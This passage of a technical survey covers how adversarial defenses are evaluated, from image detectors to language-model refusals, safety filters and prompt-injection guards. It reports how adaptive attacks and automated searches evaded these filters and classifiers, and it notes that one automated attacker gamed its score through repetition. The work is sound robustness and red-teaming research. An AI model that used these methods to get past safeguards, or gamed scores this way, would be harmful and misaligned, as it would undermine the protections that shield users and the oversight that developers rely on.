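*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defense that explicitly tests for two properties of clean images. Random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps.

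- The noise test adds Gaussian noise and rejects the image if the probabilities change by more than a threshold in L1 distance.
- The step-count test attacks the image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps. It does this once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class.

An image just across the boundary fails the noise test. To pass, an attacker can move it deeper into the wrong class, but then moving it back across the boundary takes too many steps. When Hu and colleagues attacked the noise test alone on ImageNet, the attacked images began to look as stable as clean ones after about 100 attack steps. At about the same point, the number of steps needed to move them back across the boundary rose above the number for clean images.

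Their attack on the full defense minimised the four-term loss discussed earlier. The two terms for the step-count test are low when one gradient step towards a random other class is enough to reach it, and one step away from the wrong class is enough to leave it. They gave the term for fooling the classifier a weight of 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, which was large enough that the attack fooled it nearly every time.

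The term for fooling the classifier was partly right. Its goal was the clean image's probabilities with those of the true and target classes swapped, because pushing the target class to 100% would have made the image too confident. But the attack still had to balance this term against the three others.

When attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion, the defense caught at least 49% of them on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10, with a 20% false-positive rate. Which test caught more attacks depended on the attack's learning rate. On ImageNet, with the cross-entropy version of the attack at a learning rate of 0.01, the noise test alone caught 58.5% and the targeted step-count test 20.5%. At a rate of 0.1, they caught 6.6% and 72.4%.

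The results show that Hu and colleagues' loss traded one test against the other. They take this as evidence that the two criteria are mutually exclusive for an attacker, but the results don't show that every misclassified image has to fail one of the tests, and most clean images pass both.

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss and searched along a straight line.

1. Run 100 steps of PGD from the clean image x to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′.
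2. Take the image halfway between x and x′ and run both tests on it.
3. If it resists noise but takes too many steps to change, move closer to the boundary, towards x. If it fails the noise test but passes the step-count test, move towards x′.
4. Keep halving the interval until an image passes both tests. If an image fails both, start again with a new x′.

Every image on the line is αx′ + (1 − α)x for some α between 0 and 1. Its perturbation is α times the original one, so it stays within the budget. The search uses only pass or fail results and needs no gradient through either test, which avoids the problem with the whole-number step count. An evaluator also has to check the label, because an image very close to x passes both tests by being almost clean.

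An earlier version tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image because every check runs the defense's own attack, and it still missed successes that a finer search would have found. Halving the search interval ten times gives about the same resolution as trying 1,000 evenly spaced values.

The binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either. The ImageNet result matters more because Hu and colleagues recommended the detector only where both of their assumptions hold, as they do on ImageNet. They had warned that CIFAR-10 fits the assumptions badly, because their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network and CIFAR-10 images lie further from a boundary relative to their size.

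A flaw in the code may have weakened the defense. Like the evaluation's PGD, the step-count test did not take the sign of the gradient, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defense would probably have worked better with the sign, but they did not test that version.

### A generative classifier with a divergence test

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) proposed a classifier that estimates how likely each class is to produce the given image. For each class, an encoder generates several random latent vectors (short codes for the image), and two decoders reconstruct the image and the label from each one. The classifier combines the results into one logit per class. Their fully generative models labelled fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so for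 that dataset the researchers fed the classifier features from an inner layer of the standard image network VGG16, which raised accuracy to about 90%.

One of their detectors compares the output probabilities p(x) with p_c, the average probabilities for training images of the predicted class c. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p_c ‖ p(x)) = Σₖ p_{c,k} · log( p_{c,k} / p_k(x) ),

and rejects the input if D is unusually large for that class. Suppose there are two classes and the average is 90% and 10%. An output of 95% and 5% has a divergence of 0.02. A tie at 50% has 0.37, and an output of 99.99% has 0.60. A threshold of 0.2 therefore rejects both the hesitant image and the overconfident one.

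This detector caught over 95% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST because, according to Li and colleagues, the attack leaves the top two classes almost tied. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, detection fell but the classifier's accuracy rose. They concluded that this attacker could not break both.

Four quantities make up each class's score, but Tramèr and colleagues found that three of them hardly differ between classes. Attacking only the fourth, the loss for the rebuilt label, cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The attack did not target the detector, which still caught only 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 20% of the MNIST ones.

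Getting past the detector as well took some trial and error. Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and didn't work, even though it is the very quantity that the detector checks. Matching the rebuilt label's logits to those from a clean image of another class succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 inputs. They then noticed a simpler route. On CIFAR-10, both the classifier and the detector see the image only through the VGG features Φ(x), so they minimised

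‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖².

This attack succeeded on every input. If the features of x′ and x_t are the same, everything the defense computes from them has the same distribution, including the random parts, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the detector measures or average over the randomness.

Feature matching is older than these defenses. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) credits it to Sabour and colleagues, who wanted adversarial examples that resemble another image in the network's internal activations as well as in their label. Feature matching works best at a layer that feeds everything the defense uses. A later layer may be easier to match, but a detector that uses earlier layers can still detect the difference.

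### Success as a probability

The generative classifier draws new latent vectors every time it runs. Tramèr and colleagues found that it misclassified the same unaltered test image on about 5% to 10% of tries. An attacker could therefore resubmit a clean image until the classifier mislabeled it.

With r for the random draws, the chance that an image succeeds on one attempt is

q(x′) = Pr_r[ f_r(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} ],

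and the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q(x′))^m. An evaluator should report q for the attacked image next to q for the clean one. On MNIST, the attacked images each succeeded with a probability of about 90%, while the model failed on clean inputs up to 10% of the time. Part of the missing 10% may simply be the same randomness working against the attacker.

An attack cannot use the same random draws both to find an image and to measure how well that image works. If a search tries 1,000 slightly different images once each against a defense that errs on 5% of tries regardless of the perturbation, about 50 will look like successes. Tramèr and colleagues encountered this problem when a few thousand random perturbations reduced MNIST accuracy to below 50%. They traced the result to the model's unstable scores rather than a weakness against noise. Running each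 selected image again on 100 new draws would have exposed the problem, and would estimate a q of 90% to within about 6 percentage points.

They also tested a version with a fixed random seed, which left the model's clean accuracy unchanged. They attacked the rebuilt-label term, stopped as soon as an image also passed the detector, and succeeded every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a defense more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying and is often unnecessary for robustness. It advises anyone who proposes a random defense to also evaluate a deterministic version.

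### Where matching stops working

All three of these defenses used networks without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one image, within an L2 limit, to try to make its activations in the network's last inner layer match those of another image. They could get close with a small change on ordinary networks, but on adversarially trained ones they needed a limit much larger than the budget used in training. With no limit, the altered image came to look like the other image.

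Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected logit matching to fail against *The Odds are Odd* on an adversarially trained network, and left open how well the detector would do there. A failed match would not answer that, because matching every logit is sufficient to pass the test but not necessary, and adversarially trained networks still mislabel many attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues suggested adding the confidence term s₂ directly to the objective. An attacker could also return to the margins and optimize only for a wrong label and a statistic below each threshold.

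*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposes a defense that compares an input's internal activations with those of training images, and tests it with feature matching. The attack changed each input to match the image from another class whose first-layer activations were closest. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs at 0.1. It tried only one such image per input, so a failed match doesn't rule out success with another image.

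Later detectors use the same signals. *Attack as Defense* (2021) measures the time or number of steps needed to attack an input, much like the step-count test, but flags inputs that need little time or few steps. If a detector uses only this rule, a high-confidence adversarial example is the natural attack to try. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of an image with a box and finds that predictions change more easily on adversarial examples than on clean images. An adaptive test would optimise for the wrong label across many box positions, while keeping the confidence normal if the detector also limits that.

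*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on feature-based tests. It evaluates several detectors that measure distances between features, each set to a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. An attacker who included the detector's distance in the objective evaded all of them, and did so again on an adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under PGD. But the main detector comparison used perturbations with an L2 size of about 12, while changing every colour value by 8/255 gives about 1.7. Engstrom and colleagues had found that matching features becomes possible on robust networks once the allowed change is large enough, so the 2026 result doesn't show whether it can work on such networks within the usual limit on perturbation size.

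## Language models guarded by refusals and filters

When a chatbot declines a request, it abstains, much as an image classifier does when it returns no label. Many chatbots also have detectors. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The decision rule covers the model and its filters, so the system accepts a request only if the model answers it and no filter blocks the request or the answer. Rejecting harmless requests is called over-refusal, and its rate is the false-positive rate.

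A jailbreak succeeds only if the answer gets past every filter, contains the harmful content the attacker asked for, and is good enough to use. A program can check an image classifier's label against the true class, but checking a jailbreak requires judging the text, usually with another language model that makes mistakes. Because the attacker can send any text, there is no perturbation budget, and the evaluator has to limit the number of attempts instead.

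Refusing a harmful request is the right response, so it is easier to justify not counting that refusal as a failure of the defense than it is when a classifier rejects an image of a road sign. Refusing a harmless request is still an error.

### Answers that comply but don't help

Many early evaluations counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. This phrase search checks only for acceptance, which evaluators of image defenses often forgot to check.

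Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a translation-based jailbreak, and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They proposed a score that also measures quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

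To test the score, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, drawn from 17 jailbreaks and four models, and used the median rating for each response. The table compares several automated scorers with these human ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

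| Scorer | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked to rate harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search inflated every score and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones, so a researcher who used it to choose an attack for testing a defense could easily have chosen a weak one.

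The problem persists in newer comparisons. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests. Translation attacks were scored as successful 96.0% of the time by a phrase search, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. These attacks ranked first of the eight under the first two scorers and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

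The stricter scorer did not always give the lower success rate. Another attack, based on fictional scenarios, never succeeded according to the trained classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label the responses, so their results show that the scorers disagree but not which one is right in each case.

The number of attempts matters as much as the scorer, because a model that samples its words at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. In the main test, the model refused all of them. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the success rate was 100% under the phrase search and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

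Some of that 50% could come from errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of responses and scores 100 responses per request, it will wrongly pass at least one response for 63% of requests. An evaluator who keeps the best of many attempts therefore needs to check the winning responses by hand or with a second judge that wasn't used to choose them.

### The loss of quality under a jailbreak

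Some jailbreaks produce useless answers because they make the model worse at the task. Refusals can hide this effect, so Souly and colleagues measured it in two settings without them. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

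The StrongREJECT score has a gap of its own, since it rates how convincing an answer is and a wrong answer can be very convincing. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and graded the answers. With ⊥ for a refusal, A for the jailbroken model's output and y for the correct answer, they defined

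- success rate = Pr[ A ≠ ⊥ ]
- utility = Pr[ A = y | A ≠ ⊥ ]
- jailbreak tax = (baseline utility − utility) / baseline utility.

A jailbreak's tax is the share of baseline accuracy lost when the jailbreak is used, where the baseline is the same model before it learned to refuse. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline accuracy of 93.9%. The PAIR jailbreak had a tax of about 91%, which left about 8% of the model's answers correct. Other jailbreaks had almost no tax, and a jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax.

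Utility covers only the questions that the model answered, so it has the same weakness as accuracy on accepted inputs. An attacker cares about the product of success rate and utility. On a model with 94% baseline accuracy, a jailbreak that gets an answer 20% of the time with no tax gets correct answers to 19% of questions. One that always gets an answer but has a 50% tax gets correct answers to 47%.

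Nikolić and colleagues did not find a lower jailbreak tax in larger Llama models, but newer models lose less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly by experienced testers, on five benchmarks. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker would.

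Jailbreaks still make a model's answers worse on some tasks. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that requires the model to act, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

### Testing the filter and the model together

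*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defenses for language models, including four filters against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The paper tested the filters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so the evaluation measured how the whole system behaved, not just the filter's decision.

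The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack uses a standard template, while the adaptive attack uses feedback from the defended system to search for new text, with up to 800 queries. The first column of figures is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
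| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

PIGuard looks perfect when tested against the fixed attack alone. But it also nearly halves the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes, so its 71% result is worse than it looks. The researchers did not report a false-positive rate for each filter, and task completion is only a rough substitute because an agent can fail for other reasons. They doubted that the filters' remaining resistance would hold if their thresholds were set to give an acceptable number of false alarms.

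The 90% attack success rate against Protect AI excludes tasks in which the filter mistook the information the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it. Counting those tasks as failed attacks would lower the rate.

Human participants and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. In one test, an automated attacker learned to get a high score through repetition, which exploited a known tendency of language models and gave no useful evidence about the defense. The loss did not reliably indicate success, so the researchers checked all the reported attacks by hand.

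Anthropic's classifier safeguards have had some of the most extensive published testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put an input filter and an output filter around Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions about these weapons. An answer counted if a grader judged it at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of work, nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions in that much detail.

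The system in that test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. On a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. But the strong result against human attackers came from the first system, and the second had not been tested against people trying to break it.

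The first test also showed how attackers exploit a scoring rule. Many of the best submissions got high marks by producing long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues thought these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Another submission seemed universal because a software error delivered up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, but it should count in a test of the whole system, because the user received the text.

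In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems with refusal rates low enough for real use. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
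| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first system, one for the second and none for the other two. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

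The production system has the lowest rate of discoveries per attempt, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because one tester may send thousands of similar messages.

A refusal rate of 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so the share of wrongly refused requests is lower. But most traffic has nothing to do with weapons or laboratory science, so a chemist may see far more refusals than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions with their own filters.

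A few months later, Zhu and colleagues used an automated search to attack Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attacks it found got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the classifier, depending on the model, and lowered benchmark accuracy by less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the classifiers were easier to evade than hours of failed human attempts had suggested.

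Even so, these figures do not directly measure complete success. An exchange counted as getting past the classifier whether or not the answer was harmful, and the accuracy figure came from a different set of questions. When evaluators measure two conditions separately, they can't tell how often both hold. If half of all answers pass a filter and half are useful, the share that are useful and pass could be anywhere from zero to half. Here both rates are high enough that the overlap is probably large, but grading the answers to the 25 requests would have measured it directly.

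### Thresholds on models that return decisions

Some newer models choose from a fixed list of answers and report a probability for each. A company might use one to route complaints or to decide whether a flagged password is real. The company can automatically act on confident decisions and send the rest to a person, which makes the system a classifier with a confidence threshold.

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 240 examples from 16 tasks. The attacker could add text to the evidence but could not change the question or the list of answers. They ran a separate attack for every wrong answer, 990 for each model, and counted only examples that the model got right before the attack. The attacks produced the chosen wrong answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model.

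They then counted an attack only if the model had been at least 85% confident before it and gave the chosen wrong answer with at least 85% confidence afterwards.

| Models | Share of confident decisions changed with confidence still at least 0.85 |
|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| decider-4b, gpt-6-luna | about one in five |
| GLiNER2.5 | nearly nine in ten |

The threshold seems to protect the first four models well, but the attack was not designed to beat it. The search could stop once the wrong answer's log-probability led the runner-up's by 0.20 and a second call returned the same answer. With two possible answers, a lead of 0.20 gives a confidence of only 55%, and reaching 85% requires a lead of at least 1.73. On the models where the threshold worked, the typical changed answer had a confidence between 61% and 75%.

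This is the same low-confidence attack, applied to text instead of images. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise confidence, so the low figures show how often an attack passes the threshold by accident. A search that aimed for a confidence of 0.85 from the start would probably do better, but these results don't show by how much. This caveat doesn't apply to the high figure for GLiNER2.5, because each of those attacks did pass the threshold. That model was also the least accurate to begin with, at 65%.

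Attackers can also target the threshold. Attacks that failed to change the answer still pushed between 66% and 91% of confident decisions below 0.85, which sends those decisions to a reviewer. Reviewers can easily see the purpose of the added text, since it often names the answer the attacker wants. But they still have to read it, so an attacker who can't change a decision can still overload them with work.

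These measurements of forced rejection come from attacks designed for a different goal, so an attack designed to lower confidence might force even more reviews. Raising the threshold would stop more of the changed decisions but also make the review queue easier to fill.

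## How to tell that an evaluation used the wrong success criterion

A reviewer usually gets a robustness claim as a percentage, a budget and a description of the attack. The description often shows whether the attack was looking for wrong answers that the defense accepts, which the percentage alone doesn't show. Several of the cases below come from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined the published evaluations of thirteen defenses.

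| Mismatch | Sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ignores the detector | The attack's objective has no term for the detector | ML-LOO, a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%, which fell below 12% under an attack on the whole system |
| A detection rate has no false-positive rate | The paper gives one accuracy or detection rate | A series of detectors whose first stage caught 62% of attacks on MNIST, while the whole series rejected 92% of clean images |
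| The score averages over attacks | No row gives the worst result for each image | A face-recognition model with a mean accuracy of 27% over four attacks and a worst case of 0% |
| The loss rewards something other than acceptance | The defense rejects many of the images with the highest loss | Asymmetrical adversarial training, where raising the wrong detector's score raised the loss |
| The attack moves away from the predicted label, not the true one | Some images that the model got wrong when clean become right | EMPIR, a defense that combines several networks |
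| The budget is too large | It exceeds the distance between clean images of different classes | An MNIST detector tested at an L2 budget of 8.9 |

Averaging accuracy across attacks is an easy mistake to overlook because every number in the paper can be correct. An attacker needs only one attack that works on a given image, so the image counts as robust only if the defense labels it correctly or rejects it under every attack. The face-recognition model from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* had accuracies of 0.9%, 0.9%, 16.9% and 88.8% under AutoAttack's four attacks, but no image withstood all four, so even the lowest figure overstated the model's robustness.

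The gap between reported and re-measured robust accuracy can also be large for defenses that never reject an input. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, measured a robust accuracy of 26.93% for a CIFAR-10 defense with a reported 66.9%.

### Checks on the attack

An attack with no budget limit should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a clean picture of a dog that the defense accepts. This check exposed the flawed attack on the temporal-dependency defense for speech. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack that finds only very large changes also passes. A plot of the success rate against the budget is more informative, since the success rate should never fall as the budget grows.

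An adaptive attack should do at least as well as one that is unaware of the defense, because an attacker who knows about the defense can still use the simpler attack. The reviewer should compare the two on the same images, counting only wrong answers that the defense accepts. If the adaptive attack does worse, something is wrong with it, but even one that does better may still be far from the worst case.

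The defense that switches off random parts of the network, for example, caught 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was unaware of the defense. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's merged attack. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the network and optimised the image so that every version returned the target class, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

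A white-box attack, which uses gradients, should also do no worse than a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that automates several such checks, including one on the gap between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15. If the defense can reject inputs, the comparison covers only the classifier unless the evaluator runs both attacks on the full decision rule.

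An evaluator can often find where an attack went wrong by logging each condition of success, which takes almost no extra work. At every step, the evaluator records whether the label is wrong, whether the defense accepts the image, and whether both are true. The invented counts below are for 100 images at the end of an attack.

| Wrong label | Accepted | Both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
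| 98 | 4 | 3 | The attack ignores the acceptance rule or gives it too little weight |
| 6 | 97 | 4 | The acceptance term outweighs the term for the label |
| 55 | 50 | 6 | The attack trades one condition against the other, or the defense makes them hard to combine |
| 98 | 97 | 95 | The attack has broken the defense |

If a paper reports only "6% attack success", any of the first three patterns could have produced that figure, to within a few images. When each condition holds for about half the images but they rarely hold for the same image, the evaluator should try other weights or an attack that works on one condition at a time. If the overlap stays small, the defense may be part of the reason.

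### Planting adversarial examples

These checks can expose a bad attack, but an attack that passes them all may still miss adversarial examples. To test for this, Zimmermann and colleagues put known adversarial examples into a modified copy of the defense and measure how many the attack finds. They compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by finding a bad step, without having to show that the theorem is false.

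For a defense without a detector, the test works as follows.

1. Take a clean image x. Draw many random images from inside the budget around x, and one from its edge, at distance ε.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs, which gives one label to x and the inner images and the other label to the edge image. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip x.
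4. Run the paper's own attack on this new classifier, starting from x. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that gets the second label.
5. Repeat for many images. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

The edge image is an adversarial example by construction, so a strong enough attack should succeed every time. Everything before the last layer stays the same, as do any features that make the network's gradients hard to follow. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the original range, because unusually large or small logits can make weak attacks fail.

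The test used 512 CIFAR-10 images. For most defenses, each test image had 999 random inner images and one planted example. An attack had to score at least 0.95 to pass.

The test has to be hard enough to be informative. If the second label covers a large region, random guessing will find it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random images within the budget and compare their success rate with the attack's. To make the test harder, they move the decision boundary closer to the planted example, which shrinks the region the attack has to find.

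The original PGD attack left a defense by Mustafa and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 32.32%. A better version of PGD left 8.16%, and an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary left 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks dropped, while the strongest attack kept a perfect score.

Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack scores almost perfectly. If no setting allows this, the attack has failed. The evaluator has some freedom to pick a setting that makes the attack look better than it is, so the comparison with random guessing matters, and a score of 0.97 is weak evidence that the attack works if random guessing scores 0.90.

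### The version for detectors

If a defense has a detector, the detector must also accept the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the detector unchanged and redraw the edge image until the detector accepts it. They also supply accepted images at 1.75ε, outside the budget, and train the new layer to give these the second label. A feature-matching attack can use them as the clean images it needs to imitate.

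An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this regular test, because the detector was built for the original ten-class problem and may reject almost nothing in the new one. The inverted test deals with this by reversing the detector's decision. The planted example is one that the detector flags, and the attack has to find an image that gets the second label and is also flagged.

An evaluation has to pass both the regular test and the inverted test. An attack that ignores the detector cannot easily do well on both, because the detector either accepts or flags the image it produces. The original attack on ML-LOO scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one.

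Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed the test. Earlier attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, which supports the test. But Zimmermann's co-authors had helped write several of those attacks, so the test's designers already knew that most of these defenses could be broken. The other two defenses are better evidence because their evaluations failed the test before the defenses were broken.

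- ML-LOO looks for unusual patterns in how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that fools the classifier and matches the features of an accepted image. It scored 0.99 on the test and cut robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.
- A defense by Sarkar and colleagues, which has no detector, had a test score of 0.04. The evaluation code had failed to freeze part of the network, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a score of 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

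Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. In EMPIR's evaluation, the attack worked, but the evaluators had given it the predicted label instead of the true one. The test cannot expose this mistake because its new classifier labels every clean image correctly, so the two labels are always the same. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

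The test probably also misses some errors in the loss for defenses with one detector per class. In the evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, the attack raised the score of the wrong class's detector. That error cannot occur in the test, because the test's new classifier has only one wrong label. The test also needs changes for networks whose last layer is not linear, and it may be very hard to adapt to generative classifiers.

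Four attacks that had broken published defenses also failed the test, including the one on the honeypot defense. Those breaks are still valid because each attack found adversarial examples that fooled the real defense. The low scores suggest only that a better attack would find more such examples.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Zimmermann and colleagues' test needs the defense's code, but a theorem by Tramèr lets a reviewer judge a claim from the reported numbers alone. Suppose a defense that can reject inputs has a clean error of α and a robust error with detection of β at budget ε. The theorem shows how to turn this defense into a classifier that never rejects, with a clean error of at most α and a standard robust error of at most β at budget ε/2.

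The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, in three steps.

1. Run the original defense on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the defense accepts. Call it x′ and return the defense's label for x′.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

If the original defense is robust on an image x, it gives x its true label y and returns either y or a rejection for every input within ε of x. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

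If the defense accepts x̂, it must return y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the defense accepts x. The search may find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the defense must label x′ as y too. The classifier is therefore correct for every such x̂, and it can fail only on images where the defense was not robust. The bound on the clean error holds because the classifier copies the defense's answer whenever the defense accepts a clean image.

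Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Conversely, a classifier with a robust error of β at ε/2 gives a detector whose robust error with detection is at most β at ε. The detector labels its input x̂ with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the label.

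Suppose the classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2, meaning that everything within ε/2 of x gets the label y. The detector then accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so it gets the label y. If x̂ has any other label, the search can find this halfway point, so the detector rejects x̂.

Turning a detector into a classifier does not reduce clean accuracy, but turning a classifier into a detector can, because the detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier is robust at that image. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the defense that searches for a nearby input with another label, is a fast, approximate version of this detector. Its search radius is much smaller, which preserves more clean accuracy but gives less protection.

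### Applying the theorem to a claim

Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a new defense with detection. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies that a classifier exists, though it may be very slow, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr published the theorem in 2022, the best known classifier trained without external data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. The reported result would therefore have implied an advance of about 11 points in a field where progress is slow, and a reviewer would have had good reason to suspect that the attack was flawed.

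Classifiers have improved since then. The top robust accuracy on the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard in 2021 was 66.56% at 8/255, or 64.58% without extra data. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. RobustBench doesn't rank CIFAR-10 models at 4/255, but this model's robust accuracy at that budget must lie between 75.28% and 93.6%, because a smaller budget can't lower robust accuracy.

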